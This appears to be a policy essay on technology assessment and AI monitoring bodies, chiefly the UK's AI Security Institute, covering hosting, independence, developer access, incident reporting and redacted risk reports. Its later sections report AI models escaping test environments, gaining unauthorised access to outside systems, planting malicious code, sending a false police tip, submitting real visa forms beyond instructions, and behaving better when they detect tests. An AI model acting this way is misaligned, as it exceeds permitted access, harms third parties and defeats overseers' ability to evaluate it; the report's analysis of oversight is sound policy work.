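Nanotechnology also shows the method's main weakness. In 2008 toxicologists injected mice with long carbon nanotubes, a real material, and found asbestos-like damage. Research on what people said about tiny robots would not have revealed this. A unit that spends its budget on studying debates may have less left for investigating such dangers.

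Frey and colleagues reply that an assessor must judge a vision's promises realistically but also needs to explain the vision's influence, which that judgment doesn't do. They add that many nanotechnology visions were too vague for a "reality check". The reply is good in principle, but the guide only partly follows it. Schneider's five criteria for evaluating a vision are sustainability, democracy, plurality, plausibility and presence (the vision's connection to current conditions). None of them directly covers whether the technology could injure people.

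This matters for warnings as well as promises. ITAS's *Visions and ethics* includes "horror scenarios" such as a takeover by algorithms among the narratives the institute studies. Knowing who spreads such a story and why is useful, but a warning can serve someone's interests and still be true. A unit that uses vision assessment should therefore have somebody else test the technical claim, and it should publish both results together.

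### Nordmann's objection

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science in Darmstadt, made a different criticism in 2007, aimed at the ethics of nanotechnology in general. He called the problem "if and then". A writer begins by saying that if nanotechnology could one day let people live to 150, society would have to rethink pensions. A few sentences later the writer treats the "if" as settled and demands a debate about pensions now. The discussion makes the technology seem to be on its way, although nobody has shown that it is possible. Even a hostile ethicist helps the promoter by taking the promise seriously, and meanwhile neglects the problems of technologies that already exist.

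Grunwald accepted part of this. In 2010 he suggested treating far-off speculation as exploratory philosophy, which can clarify ideas about human nature, and keeping it separate from ethical advice on actual decisions. Vision assessment also avoids the slide from "if" to "then" in one important respect, because it examines the present effects of a promise without needing to assume that anyone will keep it. Nordmann and Grunwald were among the many contributors to *Technikfolgenabschätzung von soziotechnischen Zukünften* (Lösch, Böhle and colleagues, 2016), which treats imagined futures as important to assessors for their present effects and not as predictions.

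That does not remove the problem entirely. Lösch and colleagues concede that assessors help to shape the futures they study, whether or not they intend to. An official report on a vision can make it look more respectable, even if the report is critical. TAB's work on drugs supposed to make healthy people cleverer suggests a remedy. Its March 2012 newsletter presented the subject as the "disenchantment" of a hyped topic, so even someone who read only the title would learn that the promise was weak.

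Following Nordmann's advice too strictly also carries a risk, because an assessor who waits until a technology is clearly possible may have very little time left to study it. In 2007, a debate about machines that could write essays, pass professional exams and hold a conversation would have looked like the kind of speculation Nordmann criticised, yet ChatGPT did all three fifteen years later.

### Distance and influence

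The last objection to both bodies is that academics who write careful reports at a distance from politics may keep their independence but have little effect. By the end of 2001 the Bundestag had finished dealing with 17 TAB reports. Nine led to a recommendation with some content. For the other eight, members only took note of the report or did even less. When this happened to a study on protecting groundwater, the Social Democrats, then in opposition, complained that members praised TAB's reports as excellent and then did nothing with them.

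The rapporteurs answered in their review that advice usually works slowly and indirectly. The governing parties said ministries were already using the groundwater report, and a later draft law on soil protection took up the link between soil and groundwater that the report had stressed. TAB's study of new materials influenced the government's research programme before the study was finished. The examples are plausible, but the rapporteurs were judging an arrangement they ran themselves.

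Demand for TAB's studies is better evidence. German members of parliament request far more studies than TAB can carry out, whereas too few members of Congress relied on the US office. TAB has also survived every change of government since 1990, probably in part because all the parliamentary groups share in its decisions and it rarely tells any of them what to do. The drawback is that a minister can ignore a TAB report without having to reject a recommendation.

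### Generative AI and AI agents

TAB can work quickly. It published a paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after the chatbot's release. Since then it has covered generative AI in the creative industries, where its staff saw cheaper production but also serious legal and economic risks. A short study of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI) found harmful effects in many areas and examined gaps in the law. TAB (2025) has also issued rules for its own staff's use of generative AI. It is now studying whether AI could help people develop biological weapons.

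Both bodies have also written about AI agents. In May 2025 ITAS and its Austrian counterpart wrote *KI-Agenten* (ÖAW-ITA, 2025) for the Austrian parliament. The brief explains that agents can plan, use software tools and pursue goals without close human supervision. TAB published a brief on "Large Action Models", agents that operate apps and websites for their users. TAB considered them an efficient new way of using computers, but saw open questions about privacy, trust and regulation.

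The title of that brief would be a good subject for vision assessment, because it uses a term that the American start-up Rabbit popularised in January 2024 to sell a small handheld device. Reviewers soon found the device disappointing. TAB's summary describes these models much as Rabbit did, as combining fixed rules with neural networks, but the agents that succeeded were mostly general language models with access to tools. The brief was still right that agents would matter.

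In June 2026 the Bundestag's committee approved a programme that includes a fuller study of the potential and risks of AI agents. TAB will carry out the programme's projects one after another until the end of 2027. Companies were already selling agents in 2025, so many ministries and firms may have decided how to use them before the study is published. ITAS and TAB also work mainly from published research and expert reports, and do not test leading models as the UK's AI Security Institute does. They can tell the Bundestag what others have found and whose interests promises about AI serve, but they would probably miss a danger that only the developers have seen.

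## Choosing the host, the legal footing and the mandate

A government's choice of host for an AI monitoring body largely determines who pays the staff, who can dismiss the head and what happens when ministers would rather not hear a finding. An AI unit has to test private companies' unreleased products, which none of the four older bodies had to do, and it also handles secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. It therefore has to work more closely with the state than the institute in Karlsruhe does, which makes its independence harder to protect.

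### Five possible hosts

A ministry is the fastest host. Ministers can set up a unit inside a department without passing a law, hire people with security clearance and see the findings the same day. The AI Security Institute (AISI) began this way and now has more than 100 technical staff, according to its website. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests of unreleased models, and with attracting skilled people to government for less than companies would pay them.

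But ministers can change such a unit quickly. In 2025, as Rough records, they turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. They also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website then gave it a leading role in testing models from any country. The new priorities may have been sensible, but Parliament never voted on them.

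A parliament is a safer host for findings that embarrass ministers, as the US dispute over missile defence showed. However, few parliaments run laboratories, and companies and intelligence agencies may not want to share secrets with a body that answers to hundreds of politicians. A parliamentary office is therefore better suited to assessing other people's evidence than to testing new models. A parliament can also favour a particular technology. The congressional committee that oversaw American nuclear power in the 1960s was one of the industry's strongest supporters.

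Singapore chose a research institute as host, making a centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute. Academics usually expect to publish, and their careers depend less on a minister's goodwill. A contract can also keep politicians out of hiring, as it does for the German parliament's office. But many universities take research money from AI companies, so the contract would have to protect staff from pressure by those companies as well as by the government.

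A legislature can also create an arm's-length body, which has its own board and budget and works outside ministers' daily control. One example is the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which has produced the government's official economic forecasts since 2010. Closing such a body normally takes another law and an open debate. In 2010 the UK government decided to close the 40-year-old Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution and the Sustainable Development Commission, neither of which had been set up by an Act of Parliament. The Climate Change Committee, which Parliament had created by law in 2008, survived, although ministers also had more use for it. However, a law takes time to pass and may soon be out of date, as one written in 2023 might have been if it described chatbots but not AI agents.

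No single government can close an international panel. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two from any country. The United States voted against appointing its members. The panel summarises research once a year, but it has no laboratory, and its mandate excludes military uses and policy recommendations. Such a panel can't replace a national unit, but readers can compare the two, and a member of parliament can ask why the national unit never mentions a risk that the panel describes.

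### Where today's AI bodies stand

| Body | Host | Money | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, United Kingdom | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, since July 2026 | £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review, and another £120 million announced in October 2026 | No law of its own |
| CAISSI, United States | Commerce Department | About $10 million a year | The department's own decision |
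| AI Office, European Union | European Commission | Part of the Commission's budget | A Commission decision of January 2024, with powers from the AI Act |
| Scientific panel, United Nations | General Assembly | Support from the UN secretariat | A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |

None of these is an arm's-length body with its own founding law. The American center has been the least stable. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute after an executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and it has since been renamed again.

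The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers, since the Commission can fine the makers of general-purpose models that break the AI Act. The office also promotes AI, with staff who work on innovation and support for European developers. The AI Act partly makes up for this with a panel of independent experts who can, without being asked by the Commission, send the office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU.

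In Britain the debate is over whether AISI should become independent and whether it should become a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent, technical, arm's-length body without regulatory powers. The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to be a regulator under a government department, with the authority to enforce safety standards. A regulator can demand evidence, but its staff have a reason to write cautiously because each finding may cost a company money and end up in court. A body that only investigates can be blunter, but it has to rely on others to act on its findings.

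*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, leans towards having research institutions advise while a government answerable to Parliament decides what risk is acceptable. The committee also found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Five weeks later, the committee still found no legislative framework for frontier AI.

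### AISI's move to the centre of government

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department that had housed AISI. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out the plan on 22 July, and the Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AISI. Also on 22 July, an urgent question put the government under pressure to clarify its AI funding and strategy, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026). The government did not need a new law to move the institute. In October the institute's website still named the old department as its host.

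AISI now belongs to the same office as a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives the Taskforce the job of transforming public services and unlocking growth. Narayan, who attends Cabinet, leads the Taskforce and also answers to Parliament on AISI's work. If the Taskforce was about to roll out a system across the health service and AISI found it unsafe, the finding would go to a minister responsible for the rollout.

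Jade Leung also held both roles until the end of September, as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the announcement, Narayan thanked Leung for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. Nothing suggests that Leung held back a finding. Someone in that position can take a warning straight to the prime minister, but may find it harder to publish one that would hurt the growth programme.

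AISI's money has a similar history. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* shows that AISI's £240 million came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the use of AI. A minister who cut back the plan would therefore also have threatened the budget for testing AI. The additional £120 million appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, plus up to £200 million in model credits (free use of AI models) from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies' contribution may be worth twice the government's. The lab is separate from AISI, but its funding would be a bad model for a body that has to report on those two companies.

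So far AISI has published some awkward material from inside government. In July 2026 a model under test at AISI tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that AISI stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. Burnham also published the warning letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent in November. These cases are encouraging, but they embarrassed AISI itself or the AI companies, and a finding that counts against the Taskforce would be a harder test.

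### What budget forecasts show about independence

Nobody has measured how the host of an AI foresight unit affects the candour of its reports, because such units are few and new. Economists have measured something similar in budget forecasts. Finance ministries forecast growth and deficits every year, and these forecasts can later be checked against the real figures. A rosy forecast lets a government put off spending cuts or tax rises.

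In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts in 33 countries with what happened. On average, budget balance forecasts were too optimistic by 0.2 percent of national income one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. For an economy the size of Britain's, about £3 trillion a year, 1.5 percent is £45 billion. The bias was larger during booms.

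The average alone does not prove that politics caused the bias, since honest forecasters can also miss a recession. But the errors were larger when governments had more reason to be optimistic. Euro countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of national income, and Frankel and Jesse Schreger found in 2013 that governments already above that limit were especially over-optimistic and tended to forecast a quick improvement that did not come. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution supplied the budget forecasts. Similarly, Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found in 2019 that countries with a fiscal council, an independent body that checks the government's budget plans, made more accurate and less optimistic forecasts.

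Chile's experience shows that a little independence may be enough. In the early 2000s its government gave panels of outside experts the job of estimating two numbers that affect how healthy a budget looks, the long-run growth rate and the long-run price of copper. The finance ministry still did the rest of the work. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not over-optimistic, even in the boom before 2008, when many richer countries' forecasts were.

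These studies may credit fiscal councils with a difference that already existed, because governments that create councils may already be more honest than their neighbours. Independence also does not prevent honest mistakes. During the 2010s, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility repeatedly forecast a recovery in productivity that did not happen.

Some of the evidence should carry over to AI. The bias grew with the forecast horizon, as one would expect if people shade their judgment more when nobody can check it soon. Most warnings about AI concern events some years away, and many have no date. The euro result also suggests a problem for AI laws that use thresholds. If a "critical" rating from testers triggers costly duties for a model, a host that wants the model on the market has a reason to hope for a rating just below that. Following Chile's example, outside experts could set the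 thresholds in advance and decide which results count as crossing them, while the unit's own staff run the tests.

AI forecasts may not be biased in the same direction as fiscal ones. A finance minister nearly always gains from optimism, but Rishi Sunak had staked some of his reputation on AI being dangerous when his government published its scenarios in 2023. An AI unit also depends on companies for its evidence, whereas fiscal councils can see the government's accounts, so changing the unit's host would remove only part of the pressure on it. The forecasting studies are good evidence that people with a stake in a forecast skew it and that outside experts help, but they don't show how large the effect would be for AI.

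### Promoting and warning under one roof

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the classic case against having one body both promote an industry and regulate its safety. A 1954 law required it to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and also to license the stations as safe. In 1957 it published a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of the worst accident scientists could imagine at a reactor near a large city. The estimates were 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of damage.

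Seven years later, as Congress prepared to renew the law that limited the industry's liability for accidents, the commission asked Brookhaven to update the study. Reactors had become several times larger, and the new worst case was about 45,000 deaths, with contamination over an area the size of Pennsylvania. The commission did not publish the update. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the congressional committee in 1965 that the damage might be substantially greater than in the earlier study, but gave no figures. The working papers became public only in 1973, after critics of nuclear power demanded them.

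The commission had a reasonable argument for its silence. The calculation assumed that the reactor's safety systems and containment building had failed, and nobody could say how unlikely that was. The public might have read the worst case as a forecast. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted, yet the containment held and researchers have found no clear effect on public health. But the commission had accepted the same kind of worst-case figure in 1957, when the number was smaller, and it could have published the new one with its assumptions.

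In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into a research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That year it also made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, fully independent of the Department of Transportation. But splitting an agency does not immediately change its staff's habits. Five years later, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the NRC still had some of the old attitude of promoting nuclear power.

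The NRC has long faced the opposite criticism, that it makes nuclear power slow and expensive. This matters for safety too, because pollution from coal-fired power stations also kills people. A body that gets blamed for accidents, but gets no credit for the electricity a safe reactor would have produced, has a reason to refuse approval. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that it does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. An AI body that can only warn could drift towards false alarms in the same way.

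A unit close to ministers also gets more of their attention. The UK's flooding project changed budgets partly because the department that sponsored it was already writing a new strategy. Ministers tend to treat warnings from their own staff as advice and warnings from outside as criticism. An internal unit may also hear about a risky plan while there is still time to change it, whereas an independent body may learn of it only when it is announced.

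Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should help build a British industry of firms that test and certify AI, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that this would take a political decision to widen AISI's mandate. It would also give AISI an industry to promote. That industry would earn more if AI looked more dangerous, so it would have reason to welcome bad news, as British flood engineers welcomed a forecast of more flooding.

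The Atomic Energy Commission's main fault was that the same few people had both to make nuclear power succeed and to decide whether to publish reasons to doubt it. A government can avoid this while keeping its AI testers inside government. The testing body can have a different minister and a separate budget from the programme that promotes AI, and its head can have the right to see the prime minister in person.

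### How governments punish a unit

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates of job growth for May and June by a total of 258,000. Within hours President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that someone had rigged the numbers. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8. By law the commissioner serves for four years "unless sooner removed", so the president did not have to give a reason.

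The bureau continued to report bad news, estimating in September that the economy had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had previously reported. It also kept releasing its monthly reports, because career staff compile them by a published method and release them on dates set long in advance. Everyone would have noticed a missing jobs report. If an AI unit publishes only when it has something to say, a new head can publish less, and the change will be harder to notice.

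In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that she would close the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the intelligence community's long-range forecasts. This was part of a plan to cut her office's staff by more than 40 percent. No statute required the group to exist, so she could close it without a vote in Congress. The forecast series had run since 1997, and its 2017 edition included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced travel. The real pandemic came three years earlier, but the scenario was still much closer to events than most governments' plans.

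The law that founded the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, but Congress stopped funding the office. A founding law therefore has to protect a unit's head, its existence and its funding separately.

### Clauses for a founding law

The following clauses are for an arm's-length body, but most would also strengthen a unit inside a ministry.

1. The institute reports probable harms and benefits of AI, including those of the government's own AI programmes. AISI's current mission is to understand the risks of advanced AI, which does not clearly include asking whether the government's plans for AI will work.
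2. The director chooses the topics. Ministers and parliamentary committees may request studies, but at least a third of the budget goes to subjects that nobody has requested.
3. The institute does not promote, subsidise or invest in AI, and the minister in charge of AI growth does not oversee it.
4. Parliament sets a minimum budget for five years, and ministers cannot go below it without a vote. The institute takes no money or gifts from companies whose products it tests. Access that it needs for a test does not count as a gift.
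5. The director serves one term of seven years and cannot serve another. A parliamentary committee with an opposition chair must agree to the appointment.
6. The government may dismiss the director only for incapacity, serious misconduct or a criminal conviction. It gives its reasons in writing, and the same committee must agree. The content of a finding is never a reason.
7. Only a new law can close the institute or move it to another department. If Parliament closes it, its unpublished drafts go to the committee.

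The second clause could let a director waste money on pet subjects, but reserving only a third of the budget limits the waste. The German rule that every party must agree to a topic and the British habit of looking for a customer first can each leave a subject unstudied without anyone having to refuse it.

The word "minimum" matters in the fourth clause because AI changes too fast for anyone to know the right budget five years ahead. AISI's extra £120 million, for example, was half the sum it had received 16 months earlier.

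The fifth and sixth clauses follow the Office for Budget Responsibility, whose chair the Treasury can appoint or dismiss only with the consent of a House of Commons committee. These clauses would be weaker in the United States. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two federal boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, although the law let him dismiss them only for cause. An American institute might be safer inside Congress if Congress also appoints the director. The president appoints the Librarian of Congress, and Trump dismissed the Librarian the same month. The leaders of the two chambers choose the director of the Congressional Budget Office, and only Congress can remove that director.

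A parliament with a determined majority can repeal all seven clauses. In the UK, where governments usually have such a majority, the clauses mainly provide delay and publicity. Ministers would need months instead of the two days it took to announce AISI's move, and would have to defend the closure in a debate while the institute could still publish.

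## Getting evidence from AI developers

Even with a secure budget and a protected director, an AI unit needs evidence from developers. The strongest models run on the developers' own computers, sometimes for months before release, and the developers also keep the records of what went wrong. An air pollution agency can put its own instruments on a street corner, but AISI can test an unreleased model only with the company's permission.

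This dependence delays bad news and may also soften it. The accounting researcher William Mayew found in 2008 that companies were more likely to take questions on their earnings calls from stock analysts who rated their shares favourably. An AI unit that needs a company's goodwill for its next test has a similar reason to soften its findings from the last one. There is no public evidence that a developer has cut AISI off over a harsh finding. Companies gain when someone finds their vulnerabilities for free, though they would gain less if a finding could delay a product.

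AI developers themselves can be slow to learn what their models have done. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests, which it might not have done if OpenAI had kept quiet. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, it reported that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

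### Testing before release

A unit that runs its own tests does not have to rely on the company's account. By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The best tests need more than an ordinary user's access. For a pilot study in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, this included the models' raw written reasoning. Testers who read the reasoning can sometimes see that a model cheated even though its answer looks like a success.

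But a model may behave better when it detects a test. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Ajeya Cotra of METR adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has merely taught a model to do well on tests of good behaviour. A bad result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, and a unit should not report a pass as proof of safety.

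Testing at release also comes too late for models that the developer already uses internally to write code and run experiments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on internal use among ten gaps in the UK's framework. A unit should ask for access when a company's staff begin to use a model widely, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

Outsiders usually can't see when a company refuses access. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister's reply that the government does not give a running commentary on which models are under test. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported an earlier committee's concerns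 about such refusals in 2024. Keeping this private may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also spares them embarrassment when they don't. Twice a year, AISI could publish a list of the models it asked for and whether it got them before release, without revealing how the models work.

### The 17 days in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 22 September it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI.

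Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026) summarises the coverage in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model from an American company. Anthropic appeared to have complied. Both companies declined to comment.

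On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international AI safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by the first report, so AISI probably went without new models for somewhat longer.

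The American argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and every new group with access adds another way for it to leak. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and the request covered every new model, including any that posed no unusual danger.

AISI had no legal power to demand the models. The companies had only volunteered access, so ministers could not accuse them of breaking a rule. Anthropic and OpenAI had received a request from their own government and faced no penalty for withholding the models from AISI. The institute could still test the models launched in September as an ordinary customer, but by then anyone who wanted to misuse them could also buy access.

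A British law would have been of limited help. Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there. The US government could also have turned its request into an order. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Britain would therefore need an agreement with Washington as well as a law. The agreement should set a deadline for the American review, perhaps ten working days, after which AISI gets the model. Without one, US officials could keep a model from AISI indefinitely by never finishing the review.

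### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

| Arrangement | Evidence the authority can get | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agreements with developers | Whatever the company offers | None in law | None |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Documents and information on request, and access to test the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
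| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety policies and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Published safety policies | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The EU has the strongest powers of these. The European Commission can ask a developer for documents, and if those are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company for refusing access or sending misleading information. The Commission could begin using these powers in August 2026. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has no general right to test unreleased models. AISI has often been able to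 test them under voluntary agreements.

California's law gives the state more information from inside companies than New York's does, because it requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models. But it gives the state no power to test anything, and its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most categories require an injury, a death or a serious increase in catastrophic risk. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so companies may not expect every state requirement to last.

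A company that cooperates because it wants a tester's help may supply engineers, explain odd results and turn off safeguards so that the tester can see what the model can do, whereas a company acting under compulsion may send only what its lawyers think the law requires. The best arrangement is probably a voluntary agreement backed by a legal power that the unit uses only when a company refuses. The Commons committee wants this kind of backing for AISI, and the gaps it lists include powers of access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims and compulsory incident reporting.

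A government can also bargain with something the companies want. An Australian parliamentary inquiry recommended in October 2026 that companies should have to give security agencies early access to new models if they want to train them in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the inquiry also recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. A few weeks later, Burnham suggested embedding experts in the labs and said that developers should report incidents rapidly, according to Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by the chair of the Commons committee. His proposals are principles for discussion at the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, so AISI has no new powers yet.

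### Incident reports and their delays

In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting rules applied to incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of mandatory reporting among the gaps it identified.

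| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models got into Hugging Face's systems | July | Public disclosure on 21 July | Under three weeks |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare web portal | June | Disclosure in September | About three months |
| Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic told the police in early October | Two to three months |
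| Claude filed 20 incomplete US visa applications | May and August | Public disclosure on 9 October | About five months for the earliest |

The Philadelphia case shows why a deadline alone may not be enough. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Claude sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September and the police heard about it in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Laws like California's count the deadline from when the company discovers an incident, so a 15-day limit would have changed almost nothing. In the Australian breach, a reporting deadline would likewise have helped only if OpenAI knew about the breach before September. A better rule would also require developers to check the logs of any agent with internet access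 within, say, a week of each test. Companies should have to report the dates of the event, its discovery and the first notice, so that a unit can see which step was slow.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In the visa case, Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications, so a rule limited to actual harm would not have covered the episode. According to Hoefer, voluntary guidance that US agencies published in October 2026 probably would. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also asks developers to share near-misses,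 which are events that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. It does not count cases where an attacker tricks a model into doing something, since that is a different kind of failure.

Companies have a reason to leave things out of these reports, because a candid one states what failed, which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew at the time, all of which would interest a plaintiff or prosecutor. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. An AI unit could offer similar protection for prompt reports of near-misses. The protection should not extend to cases in which someone was hurt, or a negligent company could escape responsibility by reporting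 the incident.

Developers sometimes leave details out of published reports to protect other people. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic did not name the organisations whose websites Claude had misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It did inform the White House and each government agency concerned. A monitoring body needs the full version of such a report, because it can't look for patterns across companies without knowing which systems their models attacked.

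### Company documents and redactions

Developers' reports on their own models contain evidence that no outsider could collect. For example, Anthropic revealed in its August 2026 risk report that filters against bioweapon questions had been off for 11 months on 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company also downgraded its February verdict. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, but the February report had given anyone who relied on it too favourable a picture. METR (2026) had separately reviewed the part of the February report on AI that automates research, and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion that the risk was very low.

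A summary can be accurate and still leave out the most worrying part. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which is much closer to 2 than the uncertainty in any such estimate. A minister who read only the public version would have thought the speed-up was safely below 2.

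In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and the same August report lists a revision to it among the changes to the company's safety policy. A monitoring body should keep a copy of every version so that it can tell when a company has stayed below a threshold only because the threshold was changed.

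A confidentiality agreement can let a developer decide whether outside findings are published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that METR's terms with Anthropic for the October 2026 review let the company veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, readers cannot know whether it has blocked other reviews.

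For a larger study in November, METR had better terms but could publish less of its evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts and interviews with staff, among other things. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could state their overall conclusions freely, and could disclose that redactions had happened and whether their findings depended on them. Readers could therefore see that the published evidence was incomplete.

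Anthropic said it made these redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it gave two broader reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Instead of publishing everything, it has begun to give METR staff access similar to its own employees'. The concern about other developers is partly commercial, but it is also about safety, because a published method for speeding up AI research would help every company developing AI.

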